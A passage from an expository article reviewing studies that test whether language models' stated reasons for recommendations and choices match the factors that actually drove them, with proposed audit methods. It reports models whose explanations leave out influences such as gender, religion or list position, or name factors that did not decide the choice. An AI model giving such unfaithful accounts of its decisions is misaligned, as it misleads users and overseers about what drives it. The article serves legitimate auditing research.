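Doctors' names had small effects, so even a model that disclosed every influence on its choices would seldom need to mention them. If gender made no difference, women would get half the recommendations. The pooled effect implies that they got about 53%, so gender changed at least three picks in a hundred. The same calculation gives a similar figure for ethnicity. A model that named gender whenever it changed the pick would do so about a hundred times as often as the audited models did. For a model that gave roughly 3,000 reasons, 0.03% is a single reason.

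The models also rarely described a choice as close, which is when a doctor's name or position in the list is most likely to decide it. They declined to choose, or called the doctors equal, in only 0.39% of answers.

### One choice at a time

The audits measure average weights, so they can't show whether the reason given for a particular choice was accurate. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* with choices between two options, such as two drugs described by their efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients keep taking them). Each attribute was low, medium or high, and each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the single most important attribute. A complete answer was "A. Safety." Two other versions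 of the task used public policies and software.

For each model and task, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 answers about 400 pairs of options:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f,$$

where *p* is the probability of choosing option A and *d*<sub>f</sub> is A's advantage on attribute *f*, from −2 to 2 levels. The contribution of an attribute to a choice is its coefficient times A's advantage. The *driver* of the choice is the attribute that contributes most to the option the formula predicts.

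Suppose the coefficients are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.7 for durability and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety, two levels better on durability and equal on adherence. The contributions are 1.2, −0.9, 1.4 and 0, which add up to 1.7. With β₀ at zero, this gives drug A an 85% chance of being chosen. The driver is durability, so a model that always named the attribute with the largest coefficient, here efficacy, would be wrong about this choice.

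On 100 new pairs of options, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69%, so the fitted weights capture something about how each model decides. The attribute the model named matched the driver in only 61.0% of answers.

The definition of the driver causes some of this disagreement. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, which the model will seldom give as its reason. If it never does, the match among correctly predicted choices is 61.0 divided by 80.4, or about 76%.

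But that can't be the whole explanation. In another test, with plans to protect a hospital against cyberattacks, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model actually chose. The attribute the model named matched the driver in 64% of answers from GPT-5-mini and 56% from Qwen3-14B. This test was also harder because the models had six attributes to choose from.

### Does thinking first help?

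Freedman and Toni ran each model in two settings, one with little or no reasoning before the answer and one with more. The table gives averages over the three tasks, calculated from their results.

| | Choices predicted: non-thinking | Choices predicted: thinking | Named attribute matches driver: non-thinking | Named attribute matches driver: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
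| GPT-5-nano | 83% | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 65% | 56% | 44% |

Thinking raised the match between stated reasons and measured weights by 9 to 16 percentage points for three of the models, even though their choices became slightly harder to predict. Ministral's match fell, but its thinking setting is a separately trained version of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Its choices also became much less predictable, which by itself lowers the match.

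All of these models are small, and the two GPT-5 models used only low reasoning effort in the thinking setting. Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and the larger models' edits worked more often.

### Checking the inferred driver

The driver is an estimate, so a mismatch could mean that the formula is wrong and the model's explanation is right. Freedman and Toni checked for this in several ways.

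Two versions of the drug task replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in 0.2–0.3% of answers, and it was the formula's driver in 1.1–1.6%. Picking an attribute at random would give 25%, so neither the models' reports nor the formula's drivers are arbitrary.

Many of the mismatches were close calls. If efficacy contributes 1.3 to the chosen option and safety contributes 1.2, a model that names safety is hardly wrong. The researchers sorted the answers by the gap between the two largest contributions. The attribute the model named differed from the one that contributed most 42.0% of the time in the quarter of answers with the smallest gaps, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

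The most direct check was to change the options and see whether the model's choice changed. The researchers took the 314 answers, from three combinations of model and task, in which the named attribute and the driver differed. They either hid one of the two attributes or set it to medium for both options.

| | Choice changed after hiding it | Choice changed after equalizing it |
|---|---|---|
| The inferred driver | 59.2% | 59.6% |
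| The attribute the model named | 36.0% | 30.6% |

When the formula and the model disagreed, the formula's attribute usually had more influence than the named attribute, which may have had very little. Across all the models, two answers to the same problem gave different choices about 27% of the time when only the order of the information or the random sampling changed. Some of the changes in the table would therefore have happened anyway, though the rate for these three combinations may differ.

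Two formulas more flexible than the original gave almost the same results, matching the named attribute in 60.9% and 60.5% of answers. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that contributions simply add up.

### Recommending a financial adviser

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested newer models on a task closer to what assistants do. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, had each model choose one of 13 financial advisers for each of 100 fictitious clients. They also asked the model to name the three facts about the client that had most influenced its choice, from a list of 18 that included age, financial goals and assets. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

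The researchers changed each client's profile and asked again, rather than fitting a formula. To measure how *necessary* a fact was, they replaced it three times with a very different value and counted how often the recommended adviser changed. To measure how *sufficient* it was, they kept that fact, marked the other 17 as unknown, and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same.

Across all clients, the facts that the models named more often also tended to be more necessary (rank correlation 0.903). Within a single answer, the order of the three named facts correlated with their measured necessity at only 0.349 on average. A model could produce this pattern by citing goals, age and assets for nearly every client, because these facts usually matter, without tracking which of them mattered for a given client. The hotel audit's correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 are also averages over thousands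 of choices, so the reasons given for individual choices could be much less accurate.

The models also left out influential facts. In 57.6% of answers, at least one unnamed fact was more necessary than the weakest of the three the model named. This comparison somewhat favors the unnamed facts because it sets the best of 15 against the worst of three. Each score also rests on only three trials, so one of the 15 would often come out ahead by chance. But the strongest unnamed fact changed the recommendation 70% of the time on average, nearly as often as the fact the models listed first (73%) and more often than the second (58%) and third (48%).

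More reasoning also made GPT-5.4 less likely to leave out a more sufficient fact, which it did in 76% of answers with reasoning off and 40% at high effort. The order of the facts it named did not improve steadily.

Everyday explanations could well be less accurate than these, because the prompt gave the models a fixed list of facts and told them to consider whether changing a fact would change the outcome, which is almost exactly what the researchers then measured.

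### Grocery explanations with the right facts

In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) at Walmart studied explanations for repeat grocery purchases, such as a note that the customer bought an item in four of the last six orders. They gave 28 facts about a customer's history with a product to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored how likely the customer was to buy the product again, named three facts and wrote an explanation.

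The explanations were accurate about the facts. In 3,599 explanations based on data from the grocery service Instacart, 99.6% of the numbers matched the customer's record, and 95% of the kinds of evidence mentioned were among those the model had cited.

It was less clear that the models had cited the right facts. To test this, Cao and colleagues hid the cited facts from two conventional ranking programs trained on purchase data and measured how much worse the programs became. On the Instacart data, hiding the three facts GPT-4o cited lowered the share of correct items in one program's top three by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for three random facts. On a second set of grocery data, hiding the facts GPT-4o cited made no difference to the same measure, while hiding three facts chosen by analysing the program lowered it by 2.2 points. Each test used only 100 customers, so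 small differences could be due to chance.

This tests whether the cited facts help predict purchases. It doesn't show which facts affected GPT-4o's own score, since a model could cite an excellent predictor that had no effect on its score. For a customer, the more useful result is that an explanation can get every number right even when its choice of facts is doubtful.

### Which factors go unmentioned

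In the audits and the adviser study, models often name the factors that have the most influence overall. The factors that the audits found missing from the reasons have smaller effects, but size alone doesn't explain the omissions. In the hotel audit, chain membership had about half as much weight as list position, yet one model named chain membership in more than half of its reasons, while position almost never came up. A well-known chain sounds like a sensible reason to book a hotel, but being first in the list doesn't, and ethnicity would sound like an improper reason to choose a doctor.

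The same thing happens outside shopping. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning. In one example, changing an applicant's religion affected whether Claude Sonnet 4 approved a loan. The model never cited religion. Both times it cited the applicant's debt relative to income, as an insurmountable concern in one case and as a weakness that good credit outweighed in the other. That ratio was the same in both applications, so it can't account for the different decisions.

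Gaps also appear for factors that are proper to consider, so impropriety doesn't explain all of them. The number of reviews is a good reason to choose a hotel, and it had more than twice the weight of list position, but the models rarely mentioned it. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, nearly all the attributes were proper to consider, and the models still often named the wrong one. A reason of one or two sentences has to leave most things out, so we can't tell from an omission whether the model lacked room to mention a factor or couldn't know that the factor had influenced it.

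## Why is it hard to compare stated reasons with measured weights?

Besides the limited length of a reason, other features of the comparison can make a faithful model look unfaithful, or give a good score to a model that has no information about its own choices. Most of these problems have a remedy, and few of the remedies require many resources.

### Listing merits can look like giving reasons

Imagine a model that has no access to what determined its pick and simply lists the good points of the hotel it chose. The pooled effects in the hotel audit show how often it would mention each one. Half of the hotels had the eco-label, and the label added 11.6 percentage points to the choice rate, which averaged 20%. The models therefore picked 25.8% of the certified hotels and 14.2% of the others, so the share of chosen hotels with the label was

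$$\frac{25.8}{25.8 + 14.2} \approx 65\%.$$

For the three ratings, the choice rates were 6.1%, 16.2% and 37.7%, so the share of chosen hotels with the top rating was

$$\frac{37.7}{6.1 + 16.2 + 37.7} \approx 63\%.$$

Our imaginary model would mention the label and the rating about equally often, although the rating has almost three times the importance share. This is because half of all hotels had the label, while only a third had the top rating. The same calculation works for the other signals.

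| Feature | Share of all hotels | Share of chosen hotels | Importance share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 4.7 | 33% | 63% | 36% |
| Costs $129 | 33% | 62% | 34% |
| Eco-certified | 50% | 65% | 13% |
| 2,100 reviews | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Belongs to a chain | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Latest review 3 days old | 50% | 52% | 2% |
| Management responds | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

Management response had no detectable effect, yet it would appear in half of the reasons. The model that named chain membership in up to 55% of its reasons may also have just been describing the hotel. Baig and colleagues interpret this as the model overstating a minor factor, but based on the table, a model that mentioned the chain whenever it picked a chain hotel would do so about 48% of the time, and more often if the keyword count includes remarks that a hotel is independent.

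If we rank the signals by these mention shares, with list position last because it is not a merit, the correlation with the ranking by importance is 0.50. The audited models scored between 0.59 and 0.85, so a good part of the agreement between their stated reasons and measured weights could come from listing merits.

To test whether a model's stated reasons explain its choice or only describe the hotel, an auditor could divide the certified hotels it picked into those it would still have picked without the label and those it would not. A model that reports what mattered would mention the label more often in the second group, while one that only lists merits would mention it equally often in both.

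### A weight is an average and a reason is not

Suppose the two best hotels in a set both have a 4.7 rating and cost $129, but only one has the eco-label. If the model picks that hotel because of the label, then the label is the faithful reason to state, even if the model gives it little weight on average.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, compares an explanation of a single prediction with the effect of a change in that one case, and an explanation of a model's general behaviour with the average effect over all cases. The hotel and doctor audits instead compare reasons for single choices with average weights.

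Measuring an effect in a single set is easy when a program writes the listings. The auditor lowers one hotel's rating, changes nothing else and asks the assistant again.

### Rankings that depend on the design

Importance shares depend on the levels tested, and so does their match with the stated reasons. If the hotel audit had used only ratings of 3.9 and 4.3 and the other effects had stayed the same, the rating's range would have been 10.1 points, ranking third behind price at 30.0 and the eco-label at 11.6. A model that cited the rating in nearly every reason would then look less faithful, even though the model had not changed. Auditors can reduce this problem by taking the levels from real listings and checking whether the ranking stays the same with a narrower range of levels.

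A correlation over so few attributes is also imprecise. Baig and colleagues list eight attributes in their table of importance shares, including list position, but don't state how many they used for the correlation. To differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 with eight attributes, or about 0.79 with seven. The median was about 0.69, so the correlation is not significant for at least half of the models when each is tested separately. It is more convincing that all twelve correlations were positive, although the models read the same choice sets and their reasons were coded with the same keyword list. Gillani and Baig had eleven attributes, which would lower the threshold to about 0.62, but they report mention rates and no correlation.

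Chance also inflates the importance of signals with many levels, because the range between the best and worst level can't be negative. With 3,024 choice sets, if list position had no effect on a model's choices, the gap between its most and least chosen slots would still be nearly 2 points, about the size of the pooled chain effect. A two-level signal with no effect would typically show a gap of only half a point. An auditor could redraw the weights many times within their margins of error and report how much the correlation varies, although it would still be based on a small number of signals.

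### What fits into one or two sentences

The number of reviews ranks fourth among the signals in the hotel audit, so an explanation that correctly listed only the three strongest would always leave it out. Omitting a signal is therefore suspicious mainly when the explanation includes a less important one instead.

Counting keywords also introduces errors. "Well reviewed" could refer to the rating or to the number of reviews, and "great value" could refer to the price alone or to what the guest gets for it. If the dictionary assigns every "well reviewed" to the rating, it will miss the cases that refer to the number of reviews. A phrase like "despite being part of a chain" counts as a mention of the chain, even though it presents the chain as a drawback rather than a reason for the choice.

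In both audits, a language model also coded the reasons as a check on the keywords. Gillani and Baig used Gemma 2 2B, which is smaller than any of the open-weight models whose reasons it coded. In the hotel audit, the two methods ranked the signals in the same order, but they may still have coded many individual reasons differently. Two people could code a few hundred reasons by hand and report how many mentions of each signal the keywords missed and how many they counted wrongly.

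### Would another model have given the same reason?

Almost anyone guessing why an assistant recommended a hotel would say that the hotel had a good rating and a fair price. A match between the assistant's stated reasons and its measured weights may therefore reflect only this common knowledge. Testing whether it reflects more requires a baseline, such as a different model's reasons for the same choice.

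Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this comparison with 18 models. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with a given age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models, the predictors, then had to guess how the first model would answer for a similar patient. They guessed once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

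$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, for a score of 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped predict what they would do.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for the three strongest models in each family.

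| Model explained | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations were always more useful than substitutes written by other models, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the difference was statistically significant in every family. But the substitutes provided 88–95% of the benefit. Most of what an explanation revealed about a model would therefore also have appeared in any capable model's explanation of the same answer.

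Baig and colleagues could apply a similar baseline to their existing data by comparing each model's reasons with the weights of the other eleven. If a model's reasons match the other models' weights as well as its own, they contain no detectable information about that model. The eco-label offers the best test because its effect ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across models. The label should appear more often in the reasons of a model with a large effect than in those of a model with almost none. This comparison should include only picks of certified hotels, because a model with a large effect picks them more often and so has more chances to mention the label.

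### How much agreement is possible?

In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the attribute that a model named matched the inferred driver 61% of the time. This is better than it sounds, because no set of explanations could have reached 100%.

The choice of formula used to identify the driver is one source of error. Freedman and Toni's two more flexible formulas gave the same driver as the original in 95.8% and 92.5% of cases. A model whose stated reasons always matched the original formula would therefore still disagree with the more flexible ones in 4–8% of cases.

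The models' inconsistency lowers the ceiling much further. When only the order of the information or the random sampling differed, two answers to the same problem named the same attribute just 62.4% of the time. The formula's driver is nearly always the same for every version of a problem, so a model's answers can match it at most about as often as they name their most common attribute. If that attribute makes up a share *m* of the answers, at least about *m*² of all pairs of answers agree. With 62.4% agreement, *m* can average at most about √0.624, or roughly 80%, so the 61% should be compared with about 80%. Some of the variation is legitimate, because the choice sometimes changed and a different choice needs a different reason.

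Mayne and colleagues measured the highest score that random variation in the answers would allow for two models. They asked each question many times and calculated the score of a predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer, which was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' actual explanations, the score was about 35% for both, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

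### Asking for a reason can change the choice

Asking for the reason before the choice rather than after it hardly changed the weights in the hotel audit, and it changed the main effects in the doctor audit by at most a few points. But the models had to give a reason in both orders, so neither audit measured what they would choose without giving one.

Asking for an explanation made a difference in another setting. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of paying $100 and a 30% chance of paying nothing. Some prompts asked for only the choice, some also asked for a one-sentence explanation, and some also asked for a brief mathematical one. The researchers compared the choices with those of an ideal player who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

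A one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the ideal player, while a mathematical one often moved them away again. The effect was larger for conversational models than for models trained to reason, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of choices. Ge and colleagues also didn't separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

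Asking for a reason may affect hotel choices less, and the easiest way to check is to run a few hundred choice sets without asking for one. The answer matters most for shopping agents, which may buy something without explaining why. A chat assistant normally gives a reason, so the weights measured when it is asked for one are the right weights for its users.

Asking for the reason in a separate message, after the model has chosen, would keep the request from influencing the choice. But the model would then produce its explanation with the answer already in the conversation, which may increase the chance that it makes up a plausible justification.

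### Asking for numbers

A reason in words doesn't show how much each signal counted, so an auditor could ask the model for numbers. Freedman and Toni did this in a fresh conversation, asking the model to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each difference between two options was. The attribute with the largest score matched the driver 61.3% of the time, about as often as the attribute named in words did. The numbers were somewhat more repeatable than the words, with two sets of scores for the same problem ranking the same attribute first 68.7% of the time.

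In some cases, the models also seem to have partly scored how much an attribute matters in general instead of how much it mattered to the particular choice. If two drugs are equally safe, for example, safety can't favour either of them and should score 0. But in three of the eight combinations of model and setting, the models gave tied attributes a positive score almost 90% of the time, with an average of about 0.3. A prompt for numerical weights should therefore specify which kind of importance to score, and including a few tied attributes is a good way to check whether the model has followed it.

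### Changing what the reason names

A more direct test treats a stated reason as a prediction. If an assistant recommends Hotel Marlowe for its excellent rating, it should be less likely to recommend the hotel when that rating is lowered to 3.9. This test requires no fitted formula or importance shares, and it applies to the choice the reason was about. Freedman and Toni used changes like this to check their formula.

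In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the approach for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short computer function that returns a random number. Its answer for a particular call was 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. An investigating model produced the hypothesis that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

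Karvonen and colleagues treat the written explanation as a hypothesis and check it against the measured change, which they take as the truth. They count an edit as having an effect if it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moves the rate by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between, which makes sense because two rates based on 30 answers each can easily differ by 15 or 20 points by chance. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, which is common when a model rewrites a conversation. An auditor can avoid this problem in a hotel listing by changing only one line.

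Looking inside the model cannot yet replace running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that translate a model's internal activity into text or labelled features, but none improved its predictions of which edits would change the model's behaviour.

Changing one signal at a time can also miss signals that matter. Suppose Hotel Marlowe is both the cheapest and the best rated hotel in its set, by a wide margin on each. Either advantage might be enough for the assistant to pick it, so raising only its price or lowering only its rating might not change the pick. The test would then show no effect for either signal, although a reason naming both would be sensible. Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier tests for varying a single concept, and their own similar cases differ in up to two features.

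Their method also shows that an explanation can mislead. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. For 6–15% of explanations across the models they compared, all five predictors guessed wrong about a similar case.

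### Comparing implied and actual effects

Testing only the factors an explanation names can't reveal the ones it leaves out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore measured the effect of every relevant fact in a question, whether or not the model mentioned it.

They had GPT-4o identify the concepts in each question, such as a person's wealth or a patient's symptoms, and write versions in which one concept was missing or had a different value. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The *causal effect* of a concept *C* in question *x* is the average change in the distribution of answers, measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

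$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{y} P(y \mid x_k)\,\ln\frac{P(y \mid x_k)}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where *x*₁ to *x*<sub>K</sub> are the changed versions and *y* runs over the possible answers. Suppose a model choosing between two hotels picks Marlowe 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time without its eco-label. The label's effect is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38. If having fewer reviews lowers Marlowe's share only to 70%, the effect of the number of reviews is 0.03.

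The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present a concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the implied and causal effects across the concepts in a question. Because estimates from a small number of answers are noisy, Matton and colleagues estimated the causal effects for all questions jointly, using a Bayesian hierarchical model. The model assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size, so the estimate for each question also uses data from the others. They estimated the correlations in a similar way because each question contains only a few concepts.

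They tested three models, all now old, on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals.

| | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much for the study to establish which model is most faithful. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man volunteer at a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. The model has to decide who is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as an option.

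| | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: share of explanations | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always answered "undetermined", and their explanations cited the men's ambiguous behavior. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious, perhaps because of safety training, but their explanations almost never mentioned it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question despite leaving out a large influence, so a high score doesn't rule out a serious omission.

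In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. The implied effect is also still a mention rate, so a model that routinely describes a fact gets credit for mentioning it whenever that fact matters.

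A hotel audit would avoid the editing errors, because a program can change a listing exactly, and the signals are independent by design. If a model always repeats its pick, the divergence formula gives an infinite value when a change makes the model pick a hotel it never picked before. For these models, an auditor can instead count how often each change alters the pick.

### A fair test for hotel recommendations

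These methods could be combined into a test that costs about as much as the existing audit:

1. Draw 300 choice sets, with levels taken from real listings. Ask the model to pick a hotel and name the signal that mattered most. Run the same sets without asking for a reason, to see whether the request changes the picks.
2. In each set, give the chosen hotel a worse level of each signal in turn, then restore it and move it to another place in the list. With seven signals, this takes at most eight more calls per set. A model that always repeats its pick needs about 3,000 calls in all, and a less consistent model needs several calls for each version.
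3. Count how often a change to the named signal alters the pick. This is the model's hit rate.
4. Calculate the same rate for signals named by another model that picked the same hotel. This is the baseline.
5. Count the sets in which at least one of the changes alters the pick. This is the ceiling, since no choice of a single signal could do better.

The score is then

$$\frac{\text{hit rate} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}.$$

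If the model's reasons have a hit rate of 60%, another model's guesses have a baseline hit rate of 50%, and the ceiling is 80%, the reasons provide a third of the possible improvement. With 300 sets, the margin of error on this 10-point advantage would be at most about 8 points, so detecting a 3-point advantage would take several thousand sets. The auditor would have to change two or more signals together to alter the pick in the 20% of sets where no single change does.

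## Can a model report its own weights when asked?

A model that gives a poor reason for a choice might still correctly report how much weight it gives each attribute when asked. Hotel choices are a bad test of this because anyone can guess that ratings and prices matter. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to have preferences that nobody could guess. The models reported these preferences moderately well, and more accurately after training in how to report them.

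### Teaching a model random weights

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which means that they trained the models further on new examples. The examples showed choices by 100 invented agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. A program drew five weights for each agent at random, from −100 to 100, and the agent preferred the option with the higher score

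$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i* and *o*ᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that all attributes have the same range. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A condo at 0.9 of the range for height and 0.8 for area scores −72 + 32 = −40. One at 0.2 and 0.3 scores −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

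The researchers trained each model on 50 choices per agent without ever showing it the weights. The model then made 50 new choices per agent, and they used a logistic regression on those choices to estimate its revealed weights. They also showed it ten more pairs of options per agent, asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute without letting it state a choice, and averaged the ten answers. Every question came in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't work out its weights by looking back at its choices.

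| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights and the agents' intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Stated and revealed weights, after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with weights stated by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Stated and revealed weights, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untaught preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
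| Untaught preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The weights were random, so common sense wouldn't help a model guess them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. But fine-tuning might have left some of a model's ordinary preferences in place, and the model could have guessed those. To check, the researchers asked the original models for the weights. Their answers were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models used.

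The correlation of 0.54 is slightly too low as a measure of GPT-4o's accuracy, because the revealed weights are estimated from only 50 choices per agent and contain some error. The error can't be large, because the revealed weights correlate at 0.84 with the intended ones. If the errors are random, removing them would raise the correlation to at most about 0.64 (0.54/0.84), and the stated weights would still account for only about 40% of the variation in the revealed weights.

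To give each model practice at reporting, the researchers gave it one correct report for each of 50 agents, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The examples contained nothing about the test agents, so the information needed for better reports must already have been in the models, and practice made them better at expressing it.

The last experiment is the closest to a hotel audit because it used preferences that the researchers had not taught. The models chose on behalf of 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and practice at reporting again made their stated weights more accurate. But these preferences were not set by random weights, so a model could use common sense both to choose Jean Valjean's cereal and to guess what he cares about. This test therefore needs another model's stated weights as a baseline. Practice may also have taught the models how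 to use the scale, for example that a negative number means wanting less of something.

### Accurate reports without introspection

A model could report Macbeth's weights accurately without observing anything about its own decisions. During fine-tuning, it may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings as a fact about him, like his being Scottish, and it may recall that fact when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models introspect.

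Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that fine-tuning changes how a model chooses and may separately change how it describes its choices. The description could then be accurate without depending on the process it describes. A correct report is useful to a traveller either way. The difference matters when nobody can check the report, because a description learned separately may be wrong in situations that training didn't cover.

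Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that can't be recovered from the prompt, and the model must represent its own processing as such, not merely be affected by it. They consider the random-weight experiment the best controlled of the positive results and accept that it deals well with the first condition, but it leaves the second open. They also note that an outsider can estimate the weights by collecting the model's choices, as an audit does.

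Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is more favourable. He cites a study in which researchers made a model seek risks by adding a learned vector to its internal activity, and the model could still report the tendency. He thinks this suggests that such reports come at least partly from introspection. But a vector that represents risk could directly push both the choices and the self-description towards risk, so Morris and Plunkett's objection applies here too.

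### Where the report comes from

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models, whose internal workings they could examine. In one example, a model chose hotels for Prometheus by distance to the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age of the building.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to report its new weights with any accuracy, and only late in training. At an early checkpoint of a tuned version of that model, the weights revealed by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights but at only 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up reporting weights somewhat opposite to those revealed by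 their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

Of 15 training runs with Google's Gemma 4, only some that used the 31-billion-parameter version produced both accurate choices and accurate reports. Accurate choices therefore don't guarantee accurate reports, and a developer could change the accuracy of an assistant's explanations without changing its recommendations.

How accurately a model reports a preference seems to depend on where in the network the preference is stored. A language model processes text through a series of layers. One model's reports were otherwise poor, but became much more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Training only later layers did not help. They suggest that a preference stored in a late layer can still influence whether the model answers A or B, but comes too late for the layers that put knowledge into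 words.

They then compared 32 fine-tuned models that reported accurately with 32 that chose equally well but reported badly. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated the similarity between the two patterns. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The accurate reporters therefore used more of the same parts for both tasks, which is evidence against training having two entirely separate effects. It doesn't show that the models observe themselves choosing, since they could also use a stored fact about Prometheus for both tasks. The two groups' scores overlap, so the measure doesn't reliably identify which individual models report accurately.

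Plunkett took part in both studies, so a fully independent replication would still be valuable. The models tested are far from the strongest available in late 2026. Larger open-weight models gave more accurate reports, so current frontier models may do better. Reasoning may help too. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter model gave fairly accurate reports even early in training if it could reason before answering.

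### Stated probabilities

A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model could score well on these tests while badly misstating how strongly price affects its choices. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, found an error of this kind in GPT-4o. They had it choose between Huggies diapers at 30 cents each, Pampers at 25 to 40 cents each, and neither, repeating the question 1,000 times at each of 16 Pampers prices.

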